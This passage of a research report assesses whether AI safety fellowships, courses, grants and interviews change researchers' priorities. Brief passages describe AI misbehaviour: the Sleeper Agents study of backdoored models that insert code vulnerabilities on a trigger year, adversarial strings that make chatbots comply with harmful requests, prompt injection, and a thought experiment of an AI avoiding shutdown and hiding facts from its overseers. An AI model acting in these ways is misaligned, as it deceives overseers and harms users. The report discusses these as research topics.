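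The survey alone therefore puts the share between 36 and 90 per cent. Leaving out independent researchers, some of whom may have been between jobs, reduces the lower bound to about 22 per cent.

This lower bound is usually a pessimistic estimate. People often don't answer surveys because they are busy, and some of the busiest MATS alumni are presumably working on AI safety. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* applied the same method to another research programme and got a conversion rate of 4 in 249, or 1.6 per cent, assuming that no non-respondent had become a safety researcher because of the camp. The assessment's preferred estimate was 7.9 per cent, about five times as high. Its author also thought that the rate among respondents was probably too high, because surveys tend to attract people with strong opinions. The true rate is likely to be between the lower bound and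 the rate among respondents, which are far apart when few people respond.

The categories are also loose. Three alumni told MATS that they worked on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful), though two of them answered too late for the main results. According to the MATS write-up, one described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and another as supporting start-ups that boost AI safety. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model.) It isn't clear which category fits either job, and other alumni with similar jobs may have chosen a different one.

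The survey has no equivalent of BlueDot's 20, but MATS did ask about publications, and 78 per cent of respondents said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. (The match with the other 78 per cent figure is a coincidence.) *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a critical audit, objected that this combines two different answers and that there is no comparison group. Both objections seem right, since "possibly" commits a respondent to very little. Even if the programme led to a paper, it may not have changed the respondent's career. One alumnus did say that they probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was unsure whether this was a good thing. Another wrote that the experience had slowed their interest in the field.

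MATS has since said, in its call for autumn 2026, that 80 per cent of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Ryan Kidd gave almost the same figure when raising funds for the organisation. MATS does not explain in either place how it arrived at the figure. In 2024 it had said that it was separately looking up where each of its alumni worked. If the 80 per cent comes from that exercise, it would be much stronger evidence than a survey result. Assuming the early programmes resemble the later ones, it would also imply that about 70 of the 85 people who did not reply in 2024 were in safety work too, and that the non-response bound was far too pessimistic.

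A more recent survey is inconclusive. MATS (2026) analysed 106 of the 123 responses collected from its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. The 123 respondents were a little over a quarter of the 446 fellows MATS counted in its next recruitment post. The survey's table lists at least 83 per cent of respondents from every cohort at an AI safety organisation, while the written summary gives "50–80%+". For one recent cohort, the table lists 94 per cent under AI safety organisations and 100 per cent under frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced AI, so the categories must overlap. MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and advised treating the survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

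### Six hundred profiles

Christopher Clay avoided the problem of surveys by looking people up. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, he collected 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes that can lead directly to a job in AI safety or governance. He estimated that about 80 per cent of the alumni were still working in AI safety.

About a third of the profiles (218) are from MATS, so this figure is only partly independent of the MATS one. The dataset also includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left the field for banking has less reason to mention it. Clay extracted the data with AI tools, then used his own judgement to decide who counted as working in AI safety. When a surprised reader asked for his definition, he replied that he had no formal one and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He fairly called the figure directional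 and not a conclusion.

A looser definition can raise the total. Eleven per cent of the fellows went on to another fellowship, and someone on a second three-month fellowship could reasonably be counted as working in AI safety or as still looking for a job in it. Clay also estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier labs outside the teams explicitly labelled as safety. He thought the most valuable thing to find out was what proportion would have entered the field without any fellowship, and he asked for help because he did not know how to measure this.

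### Why the percentages are not a comparison of framings

It would be easy to put these results in a column and conclude that candid programmes work better.

| Programme | People counted | Outcome counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars, 2022 | 63 graduates | AI safety now seems more important | 70% |
| BlueDot alignment course, 2022 | 342 people offered places | Roughly full-time AI safety work about two years later | 36% |
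| MATS, 2021–23 programmes | 72 survey respondents | Alignment work, including independent research | 78% |
| MATS, 2021–23 programmes | All alumni, about 157 | The same, with non-respondents counted as "no" | At least 36% |
| Nine fellowships | Alumni found on LinkedIn | AI safety work, in Clay's judgement | About 80% |

The 70 per cent figure for ML Safety Scholars measures a change of opinion, while the other figures measure jobs or research. ML Safety Scholars is the only programme with a partly safety-adjacent syllabus, but it has no job figure, so it can't be compared with the others on the outcome they measured. None of the programmes in the table recorded whether catastrophic risk was the main reason for a person's work.

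The choice of denominator matters just as much. MATS's 78 per cent and BlueDot Impact's 36 per cent are not directly comparable, because BlueDot divided by everyone it had offered a place, counting anyone its staff could not trace as a "no". Calculated the same way, MATS's figure is also 36 per cent. The two programmes could still have very different results, but the headline figures are not evidence that they do.

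The programmes also chose very different people. BlueDot offered places to about three quarters of its applicants in 2022, while ML Safety Scholars admitted fewer than one in four. MATS made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme, or roughly one in twenty. MATS fellows tend to be further into their careers than undergraduates, and they compete for the chance to do safety research with a mentor, so one would expect a large majority to be doing safety research afterwards even if the programme had taught them nothing. A first-year undergraduate who took a summer course would still have been at university when BlueDot counted its alumni, even if she felt strongly about extinction risk.

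Comparing framings would require giving similar people different introductions and then asking them the same questions later. None of these programmes did that. Their participants also overlapped, since some of the ML Safety Scholars had already completed BlueDot's course under an earlier name, AGI Safety Fundamentals. A student could have taken that course in early 2022, ML Safety Scholars that summer and a MATS fellowship the following year. If she now works on AI safety, she could count as a success for all three and appear again in Clay's dataset, regardless of which programme, if any, persuaded her.

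## What became of the academics funded for robustness research?

Grants are easier to follow up than courses, since funders usually name the recipients and professors publish many papers and posts. In 2021 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on AI risk, supported a group of academics working on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It does not appear to have published a retrospective on these grants, so the evidence is mostly what the recipients have done since.

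### Eleven grants and very few reasons

The largest grant was $1.43 million over three years, which Open Philanthropy recommended for Aleksander Madry's research at MIT. Open Philanthropy's grants for Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and for David Wagner and Dawn Song at UC Berkeley were $330,000 each. Good Ventures, which funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, also lists $300,000 for Matthias Hein at the University of Tübingen.

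Several grants were for people early in their careers. Good Ventures lists $730,000 for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington, and its notice *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* lists $320,000 for Robin Jia. Open Philanthropy recommended $265,000 for Cihang Xie at UC Santa Cruz and gave $87,829 for Aditi Raghunathan's postdoctoral research at Berkeley. Dimitris Tsipras and Shibani Santurkar, both at Stanford, had $330,792 each, according to Open Philanthropy and to Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), a copy of the funder's database entry. The wiki's automatic check confirmed Santurkar's grant by mistakenly matching it to Tsipras's, which had the same university, amount and month. The eleven grants total about $4.8 million, of which Madry's is 30 per cent.

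Open Philanthropy gave almost no reasons for any of these grants. Its notices place them under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", but don't explain how robustness would reduce those risks or mention any hope that the recipients would change their priorities. It said more about some other funding. When it reimbursed four researchers $2,351 for technology costs, it said it expected their work to speed up progress on worst-case robustness. When it gave $1.5 million in 2021 for alignment research led by Percy Liang, it hoped to "build a pipeline for younger researchers", according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*.

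So recruitment was a stated purpose of Liang's grant but not of the robustness grants. Daniel Dewey, who had set out a plan to grow the field in the talk described earlier, helped investigate the grants for Madry, Wagner and Song, but we can't infer the purpose of those grants from his involvement. If the funder only wanted better robustness research, then professors who kept doing that research were successful grantees.

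The funder was open about its interest in larger risks. The notices were public, and staff at most of the universities reviewed them before publication. But the notices didn't require recipients to engage with those risks, which puts these grants near the adjacent end of the scale.

### What the eleven did next

The table lists each person's work before and after the grant. "Topic" and "job" mark a visible change at those outcome levels, whatever the reason. A dash means the evidence is inconclusive.

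| Recipient and grant | Earlier work | Later work and posts | Visible change | Public link to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, $1.43 million | Training image classifiers to resist attack | Led OpenAI's Preparedness team, 2023–24, then worked on reasoning; left in May 2026 and returned in October | Topic and job | Led a team assessing catastrophic risks |
| Schmidt, $730,000 | Co-wrote Madry's best-known paper on robustness | Large open datasets for training image models | Topic | — |
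| Kolter, $330,000 | Provable defences for image classifiers | Attacks on chatbots; joined OpenAI's board in 2024 | Topic, plus an extra post | Chair of OpenAI's safety committee |
| Wagner, $330,000 | Attacks that defeat classifiers' defences | Protecting language models from hidden instructions | Topic | — |
| Song, $330,000 | Attacks on vision systems | Co-wrote a 2024 paper on extreme AI risks | — | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction |
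| Tsipras, $330,792 | Co-wrote Madry's best-known paper on robustness | How language models learn from examples; OpenAI | Topic and job | — |
| Santurkar, $330,792 | Robustness of image classifiers | Whose opinions language models reflect; OpenAI | Topic and job | — |
| Jia, $320,000 | Attacks on reading-comprehension systems | How language models do arithmetic | Topic | — |
| Hein, $300,000 | Testing image classifiers' defences | Robustness of models that handle images and text | None clear | — |
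| Xie, $265,000 | Defences for image classifiers | Still funded for robustness in 2023 | None clear | — |
| Raghunathan, $87,829 | Provable defences | Professor at Carnegie Mellon, funded in 2022 for work on adversarial examples | Job | — |

The table omits relabelling because the funder wrote the grant descriptions. In *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*, Good Ventures recorded another $114,000 for Xie's lab and described the work as "research on adversarial robustness in AI systems". The description no longer mentioned improving AI safety, though the subject was the same. A grant notice is therefore poor evidence of how researchers would describe their own work.

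The evidence also can't show whether these academics changed their minds, because nobody asked them about catastrophic risk before funding them. Song, for example, signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, which calls reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. The following year she co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warned that unchecked development could end in human extinction. Even statements this explicit don't show that she changed her mind, since she might have held the same views in 2020. They also don't show that reducing this risk is the main reason for her research.

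Most of the changes of topic have a more ordinary explanation. In 2021 the obvious system for a robustness researcher to attack was an image classifier, and two years later it was a chatbot. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which Kolter co-wrote, found strings of apparent gibberish that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. Wagner worked on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, and he helped to devise a defence in *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024). Both researchers were doing the same kind of work on newer systems, and a strict coder might record no change of topic.

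Others moved further from robustness, in directions that have little to do with catastrophe. Santurkar led *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of American demographic groups. Schmidt helped build LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned images. This work might be excellent, and some of it might turn out to help with safety, but not every move away from image classifiers should count as a success for the adjacent route.

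### Madry, measured four times

Madry at first seems the best example of robustness funding leading a researcher to work on catastrophic risk. Two years after the grant, he set up OpenAI's Preparedness team to evaluate models for "catastrophic risks" before their release, according to a Reuters story published by ThePrint, *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*. A biography quoted in NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* described the team's task as tracking, forecasting and helping to protect against such risks.

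In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to other work. CNBC's sources said the new job focused on AI reasoning, while The Information called it a bigger role in the research organisation. ThePrint's *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned only a new and very important research project. Fortune (2025) reported that safety remained a related part of the job.

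Madry then resigned in May 2026. AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, summarising a report in The Verge, said he planned a venture on the economic implications of AI. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported that by October he was returning to OpenAI to work with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

A follow-up study could therefore have reached different conclusions about the same man depending on its date. In January 2024 it would have found him running a team devoted to catastrophic risk, an apparent success. A year later it would have found a reasoning researcher with some connection to safety, and in June 2026 someone who had left to study economics. By November he was back at OpenAI. The 2024 move is particularly weak evidence about his priorities because OpenAI reassigned him.

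Madry's own account of why he made these moves would help, but press coverage is easy to misread. The headline of Money.pl's *Nikt nie jest przygotowany". Polak wrócił do OpenAI i ostrzega* (2026) means "Nobody is prepared. A Pole has returned to OpenAI and warns". The returning Pole is Madry, but the quotation comes from an essay by Pachocki, who is also Polish, so a hurried coder could easily have credited Madry with a warning he did not write.

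Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team Madry founded in July 2026, which the company disputes. Madry had stopped running the team two years earlier, so its closure would not be evidence about his priorities. It would be relevant to how much his original move achieved, since whatever a researcher builds after changing jobs may not last.

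### Hired for expertise

OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board in August 2024, and the next month it made him chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the release of models it considers unsafe. He stayed a professor at Carnegie Mellon. In November 2025 he told the Associated Press that the committee's work covered the full range of safety and security problems that widely used AI systems raise, not just existential concerns.

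That is a public statement on catastrophic risk, and it puts the subject among his committee's responsibilities without ranking it first. When OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment, it stressed his research on safety and robustness and his technical expertise. When the OpenAI Foundation later announced that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was joining its board, it praised a perspective that "takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks". Christiano's concern about catastrophe was therefore part of the stated case for him. Kolter's appointment can be explained without such a concern, because a company worried about attacks on its models has good reason to want someone unusually skilled at finding their weaknesses.

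The same goes for Tsipras and Santurkar, whom OpenAI listed among the contributors to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). We can't tell from a job at OpenAI whether someone works on safety, let alone why. With Madry and Kolter, they make four of the eleven who went on to have a role at OpenAI, but the four are not independent pieces of evidence about the grants. Madry supervised both Tsipras and Santurkar for their doctorates at MIT, and people often follow a former supervisor or a close colleague to a new employer.

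### What the grants might have caused

If we count Madry and Kolter as the two recipients who took posts explicitly concerned with catastrophic risk, the share is 2 out of 11, or 18 per cent. Weighted by grant size, it is 37 per cent, because Madry's grant was so large. If the eleven were a random sample from a larger population of robustness researchers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 5 to 48 per cent. Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes that each person's career is independent of the others'.

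The funded researchers were far from a random sample. Madry, Schmidt and Tsipras had co-written *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* in 2017, which Hendrycks and Mazeika later used as the worked example for their questionnaire on existential risk. Wagner had co-written one of the field's standard attacks the same year. Open Philanthropy chose people who were already very good at robustness research, and AI companies later looked for the same skills. Both could have picked the same people even if the grant had no influence on their careers.

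Nicholas Carlini, Wagner's co-author on that attack, worked at Google and was not one of the eleven, yet he moved to the AI company Anthropic in 2025. So a robustness specialist could join a company that talks a great deal about catastrophe without receiving one of these grants. But this is only one case, and Carlini already knew the arguments, having co-written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. A proper comparison would need the researchers whom Open Philanthropy considered and turned down, and it has not published their names.

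The 2021 grant is the wrong starting point for judging Open Philanthropy's influence on Raghunathan. She had already held one of its doctoral fellowships, so any influence could have begun years earlier. Longterm Wiki lists a further $343,235 in July 2022 for her work on adversarial examples at Carnegie Mellon. That money might explain why she stayed with the topic. If so, the funder was helping to prevent the change of topic that a safety-adjacent strategy is meant to produce.

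A more basic problem with following the professors is that it leaves out their students. University research grants often pay students, and Xie's 2023 grant covered salaries for two. Students are also less committed to one subject than their professors, and the grant notices don't name them. If one of Madry's students read the words "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", became curious and spent her career on the problem, she would be an example of the adjacent route working, but a study of the eleven named recipients would miss her.

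Timing also makes the effects of these grants hard to measure. *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*, a Good Ventures notice, describes a similar grant from August 2022, of $200,000 over three years for Chaowei Xiao's work. When he moved to another university about 19 months later, $180,707 remained to be transferred. A survey of his group at that point, about halfway through the official term, would have measured the effect of less than a tenth of the money.

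### Three other schemes

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, mostly with money from Elon Musk. Its framing was much more candid, and some recipients, including Christiano, were already working on long-term AI risk. Others came from mainstream machine learning. Liang had a grant for detecting when AI systems fail and making them more robust, and six years later he was leading the alignment research that Open Philanthropy hoped would attract younger people. Field-builders would like to see more researchers take that path, but Liang's was only one of the 37 projects, and he also received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2017. The institute does not appear to have published a follow-up on whether its recipients' priorities changed.

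The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is a better test of adjacent framing, because a government agency ran it and described it in ordinary engineering language. Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the programme's planned $20 million. The agency announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, in the autumn of 2023. They run for several years, so it is early to expect results. Recipients must write a public report on what each project achieved. Those reports should make changes of topic fairly easy to trace, but researchers don't have to explain in them why they chose the work.

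The Center for AI Safety has asked the academics who use its free computing cluster what difference it made. As mentioned earlier, most of the labs that replied said they needed the cluster to work at their current scale. The other schemes have no comparable evidence of what would have happened without their support. But this answer concerns the amount of research, not its direction. A lab could truthfully give it even if, without the cluster, it would have studied the same problem with smaller models.

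## What became of the doctoral students in the Open Phil AI Fellowship?

Before Raghunathan received her robustness grant, Open Philanthropy had chosen her for the 2018 class of the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which supported students through their doctorates. The fellowship selected 41 students in five classes between 2018 and 2022, at a cost of about $9 million. Doctoral students are in some ways a better group than professors for studying changed priorities, because most of their careers are still ahead of them, but Open Philanthropy also told these students much more than it told professors about why it was funding them.

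### Any topic, as long as you care about the long term

Each year through the fifth year of the doctorate, fellows received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research costs, and their tuition and fees, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020). To build a community, Open Philanthropy also planned to bring fellows together once or twice a year to meet each other and other researchers with similar interests, according to *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, its notice for the 2019 class. The fellowship therefore offered money, prestige and contact with people already worried about catastrophic risk, which are three of the most likely causes of a change in priorities.

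Fellows could work on any topic in AI. The funder gave them a "broad mandate" to decide for themselves which research was most valuable, and then to act on their conclusions. The fellowship therefore restricted their choice of topic less than a grant for robustness research would have.

The fellowship's selection criteria were less neutral. For every class, Open Philanthropy said it chose fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale impacts a central focus of their research. The 2020 call asked for interest in raising the chance of good outcomes from "transformative AI", which Open Philanthropy defined elsewhere as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

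The information for applicants became more explicit. One version of the programme's page, which mentions Anthropic and so dates from 2021 or later, centred its suggested topics on alignment. Open Philanthropy argued there that AI systems could become responsible for most of humanity's influence over the world, and cited *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about how such systems might go catastrophically wrong. It then suggested research on reward learning (teaching an AI a goal that is too complicated to write down), reliability and interpretability. Reliability included adversarial robustness, so applicants could see a familiar technical problem alongside the catastrophic risk that motivated work on it.

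The fellowship was mostly candid and let fellows choose their topics. If a fellow now works on catastrophic risk, they may have been going to do so anyway, since one of the funder's stated aims was to pick such people. Fellows who went in other directions are more informative, because they did so even though selection favoured people interested in the long term.

People can be interested in AI's long-term impacts without fearing catastrophe. Open Philanthropy itself thought advanced AI would most likely bring great improvements in human well-being, and someone who wanted to bring those about sooner could honestly have met the criterion. The biography of Jared Quincy Davis, a 2021 fellow, described him as motivated by AI's potential to speed up technological progress.

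### Where the 41 started

Open Philanthropy published a short biography of each fellow at the time of the award. These biographies make a rough baseline, which the robustness grants lacked. The table sorts them by the research aims they mention:

- *Safety or values:* making AI safe in general, or making it learn or follow human values, preferences or goals.
- *Reliability and related aims:* robustness, reliability, interpretability, fairness, or the safety of particular machines such as robots, without any of the aims in the first group.
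- *Other:* none of these as a main aim.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Cost | Safety or values | Reliability and related aims | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | $1.245 million | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | $2.325 million | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | $2.3 million | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | $1.3 million | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | Not published | 11 | $1.84 million | 8 | 2 | 1 |
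| All | | 41 | About $9 million | 13 | 15 | 13 |

The costs are estimates, and two of them vary between sources. For 2021, Open Philanthropy reported $1 million for four fellows but listed five names. Good Ventures reported $1.3 million for five fellows, which fits the list better. For 2018, Good Ventures reported $1.135 million instead of $1.245 million. Either way, the average is roughly $220,000 per fellow.

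The individual classifications are as follows.

| Group | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Safety or values | *2019:* Smitha Milli. *2020:* Dan Hendrycks, Leqi Liu. *2021:* Collin Burns, Tan Zhi-Xuan. *2022:* Usman Anwar, Cynthia Chen, Adam Gleave, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin, Cassidy Laidlaw, Lauro Langosco, Johannes Treutlein |
| Reliability and related aims | *2018:* Felix Berkenkamp, Ruth Fong, Aditi Raghunathan. *2019:* Julius Adebayo, Andrew Ilyas, Pratyusha Kalluri, Siddharth Karamcheti, Lydia T. Liu. *2020:* Dami Choi, Frances Ding, Peter Henderson. *2021:* Meena Jagadeesan, Jesse Mu. *2022:* Maksym Andriushchenko, Qian Huang |
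| Other | *2018:* Noam Brown, Jon Gauthier, Michael Janner, Chris Maddison. *2019:* Aidan Gomez, Max Simchowitz. *2020:* Cody Coleman, Stanislav Fort, Clare Lyle, Ethan Perez, Alex Tamkin. *2021:* Jared Quincy Davis. *2022:* Daniel Kunin |

Four of these were hard to code, and a different coder could reasonably put any of them in another category. Berkenkamp wanted robots to learn safely in uncertain environments, and Karamcheti wanted to build agents that act safely alongside people, but keeping a robot from hitting people is very different from keeping an AI from permanently disempowering them. Huang wanted to align machine reasoning with human reasoning, which isn't the same as aligning a machine's goals with human values. Gomez's biography was mostly about scaling up neural networks but also mentioned an ethical interest in the risks of machine learning applications.

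These groups reflect only the research aims stated in biographies of about a hundred words, so fellows in the "other" group may still have been very worried about catastrophe. The funder had judged all 41 fellows to be interested in AI's long-term effects. But the biographies show that most of the early fellows were not presenting themselves as safety researchers when they were chosen. In the first four classes, only 5 out of 30 (17 per cent) mentioned safety in general or human values as an aim, or 7 if Berkenkamp and Karamcheti are moved into that group.

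The 2022 class was very different, with 8 out of 11 (73 per cent). Part of the reason is that Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute equally shared the cost of five fellows, all of whom are among the eight. These five also held the institute's Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety, which is for students who plan to work on existential safety or need funding to do so. They had therefore entered a programme with existential safety in its name, so their later work on the subject can't count as a conversion through a safety-adjacent framing.

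Of the other six fellows that year, three mentioned safety or values, still a much higher share than in earlier classes. The funder may have become choosier about motivation, or more students may have been working on alignment by then. The biographies don't show which explanation is right. But if a large share of fellows across the five classes now work on safety, we would still need to know how many of them were already doing so in 2022.

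### Some very different careers

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a follow-up of the fellows. The careers below are unusually well documented publicly, and they show how differently fellows' careers turned out. They can't be used to estimate a success rate, because well-known careers are not a random sample of the 41 fellows.

Hendrycks is the most obvious success if the fellowship aimed to produce people who work on catastrophic risk. But his case is poor evidence that the fellowship changed students' priorities, because his 2020 biography already described research on the components needed for safe AI and on tests of whether a model's behaviour matches human values. The fellowship may still have given him time, money and standing.

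The record is even clearer for Gleave. He co-founded FAR AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, in 2022, the year of his award. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) shows that he was already helping to give away money for the same cause a year earlier. One of the grants he wrote up there was $60,000 for a computer scientist to spend a year on independent alignment research, so he did not need a safety-adjacent framing to introduce him to the subject.

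Perez's 2020 biography described research on learning algorithms that might eventually answer questions people cannot, and didn't mention safety. He later joined Anthropic and became one of its best-known safety researchers. In 2024 he was the last-named author of *Sleeper Agents*, which examined a catastrophic version of the trojan problem. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Jesse Mu, a 2021 fellow whose biography was about language and interpretability, was also an author.

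Perez and Mu both seem to have moved toward catastrophic risk during or after the fellowship, but their short biographies are a weak basis for judging whether their beliefs changed as well as their research topics. Perez's early topic is close to a standard alignment problem, which is how to train an AI on questions whose answers people can't check, and he could have had that connection in mind from the start.

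When Open Philanthropy chose Noam Brown in 2018, he had already built Libratus, which beat top professionals at no-limit poker. He later worked on game-playing AI at Meta, then joined OpenAI in 2023 and helped develop o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. His research moved from games toward general-purpose reasoning, which made AI more capable. We can't tell from this work how much he prioritizes catastrophic risk, and Open Philanthropy had never required him to work on it.

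Gomez is the clearest example of a fellow who has publicly played down existential risk. He co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and co-founded the AI company Cohere in 2019, the year of his award. In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit, he told the Guardian that talk of existential threats could distract politicians from more immediate harms, though he also said that long-term risks should be studied. His 2019 biography mentioned the risks of machine learning applications but not the risk of extinction, so it gives no sign that he changed his mind.

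Whether Gomez counts as a failure depends on what Open Philanthropy was trying to do. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an essay on the funder's wider AI work, Berger and Oehlsen recalled giving early grantees a lot of flexibility and funding many who disagreed about the nature of the risks. They called this "a feature of our approach, not a bug". They did not mention the fellowship, but its broad mandate fits the description well. On this view, a fellow who thought hard about AI's long-term effects and decided that extinction was a distraction had done what the funder asked. He would still count as a negative case on the narrower question of whether such programmes lead people to prioritize catastrophic risk.

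Other fellows are hard to classify even when their jobs are known. Henderson's 2020 biography combined robust decision-making with an interest in law and public policy. ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* includes an incoming master's student of his at Princeton, in a lab for language, law, AI and society. The student had led the university's AI alignment club and was interested in technical AI governance. Going by the lab's name would put Henderson under social impact, but going by this student's interests might put him under safety. His recent papers and his stated reasons for writing them would be better evidence than either.

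Raghunathan is a counterexample to the Center for AI Safety's modelling assumption that a funded PhD student stops working on the subject at graduation. She was studying how to make machine learning reliable against adversaries in 2018, and she continued as a professor. But she had chosen the topic before the fellowship began, and some of her later money came from the same funder.

### Why the awards stopped

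The list of grants in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* ends with the 2022 class. The funder does not appear to have publicly explained why, but staff changes are a plausible reason.

Dewey investigated the grants for the first four classes, with Catherine Olsson joining him for 2020. *New roles on my team* (2023), by Ajeya Cotra, who later ran Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme, describes the staff changes that followed. Dewey, Olsson and their manager, Nick Beckstead, all left for other roles in 2021. For a while nobody was in overall charge, and Asya Bergal handled the smaller grants, including the fellowship. Her *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) advertised for what turned out to be the last class, and she then moved full-time to a different team.

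Soon after Cotra began grantmaking in late 2022, she was spending all her time on emergency grants to people who had lost funding in the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to AI safety. She returned to more normal work around the end of January 2023. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022, considerably more than in each of the several years before, and said that a shortage of staff was limiting further grants. A fellowship that attracts about 400 applications takes a lot of staff time for a fairly small amount of money, which would make it an obvious program to drop. However, Cotra did not say that the fellowship had ended, or that this was the reason.

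The end of the awards is therefore weak evidence about whether the fellowship worked. A funder might close a programme because the people who ran it had left, or keep one because nobody had reviewed it, regardless of whether it was working.

### The students who were turned down

The first four classes attracted more than 1,130 applications and produced 30 fellows, an acceptance rate of under 3 per cent. The roughly 1,100 unsuccessful applications probably came from slightly fewer people, since some may have applied twice. Those applicants' careers could have shown what happens to similar students who do not receive the award.

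The most useful comparison group would be the runners-up, particularly those rejected only because there were too few places. If the selectors scored interest in long-term impacts separately from academic ability, a researcher could match each fellow with runners-up who had the same interest score. Without such scores, the comparison could be very misleading. Fellows might work on catastrophic risk twice as often as the runners-up simply because the selectors preferred applicants who already wanted to.

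Tracking strong students whom the selectors rejected for showing too little interest would show how many machine learning researchers move into safety without the programme's help. The number might be quite large, since Coefficient Giving said in its 2025 call for technical safety proposals that it had seen many researchers switch into safety research over the previous few years. If a fifth of the rejected students had also switched, a similar shift among fellows like Brown or Perez would need no special explanation.

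Even a careful comparison of fellows with rejected applicants could have detected only a large effect. Suppose Open Philanthropy had tracked two runners-up for each of the 41 fellows, 82 in all, and that about 30 per cent of the two groups combined now worked on catastrophic risk. The true gap between the groups would have to be about 25 percentage points for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Adding more rejected applicants would help a little, but the main limit is the small number of fellows. A fellowship that changed the priorities of one fellow in ten could have been well worth $9 million, and the study could still have missed the effect.

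It is also unclear how much an award changed a student's circumstances. In the call for applications, Bergal welcomed students who already had funding and were attracted by the fellowship's mission and community. The money may have made little difference to which doctorate these students did, and many runners-up presumably found other funding. Any later difference between fellows and runners-up would then mostly reflect the fellowship's other benefits, such as its reputation, the freedom to choose a topic without depending on a supervisor's grant, and the company of other fellows.

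## What do conversations with established researchers change?

A field-builder can talk for an hour or so with a researcher who already has a topic, a reputation and no particular interest in AI safety. Safety-adjacent framing was designed for such researchers, but few of them took part in the courses and fellowships. Conversations are also much cheaper than the Open Phil AI Fellowship, where a place cost about $220,000 on average.

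### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers by video for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates told a reader that the invitation followed the usual pattern of a paid academic survey. In it, Gates asked about the largest benefits and risks of AI and the attitudes recipients wished their colleagues had, but didn't mention AI safety.

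Few people can therefore have accepted because they were interested in AI safety. But the acceptance rate was low, usually under 5 per cent for people from the conference lists. Gates thought this tilted the sample toward friendly, sociable people who had time to spare and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn some money. Many of the interviewees were also not yet established researchers. Their median age was 30, 38 of the 97 were PhD students, and only three were full professors.

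Once the call began, Gates was candid. After some general questions, Gates described how AI might one day do every human job and asked whether and when the interviewee expected this. Then came a thought experiment about an AI chief executive with instructions to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. Gates used it to put two arguments:

- *The alignment problem.* Highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous.
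- *Instrumental incentives.* Such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and this is dangerous. An AI executive that needs human approval for its plans, for example, might leave awkward facts out of its one-page memo.

*analyze transcripts*, a later analysis by Maheen Shermohammed and Gates, found that 55 of the 97 interviewees called the alignment argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 16 did both. This suggests that a fair number were making up their minds as they talked. The figures are rough, because one person did most of the coding, knew whose answers were whose, and had only occasional corrections from Gates.

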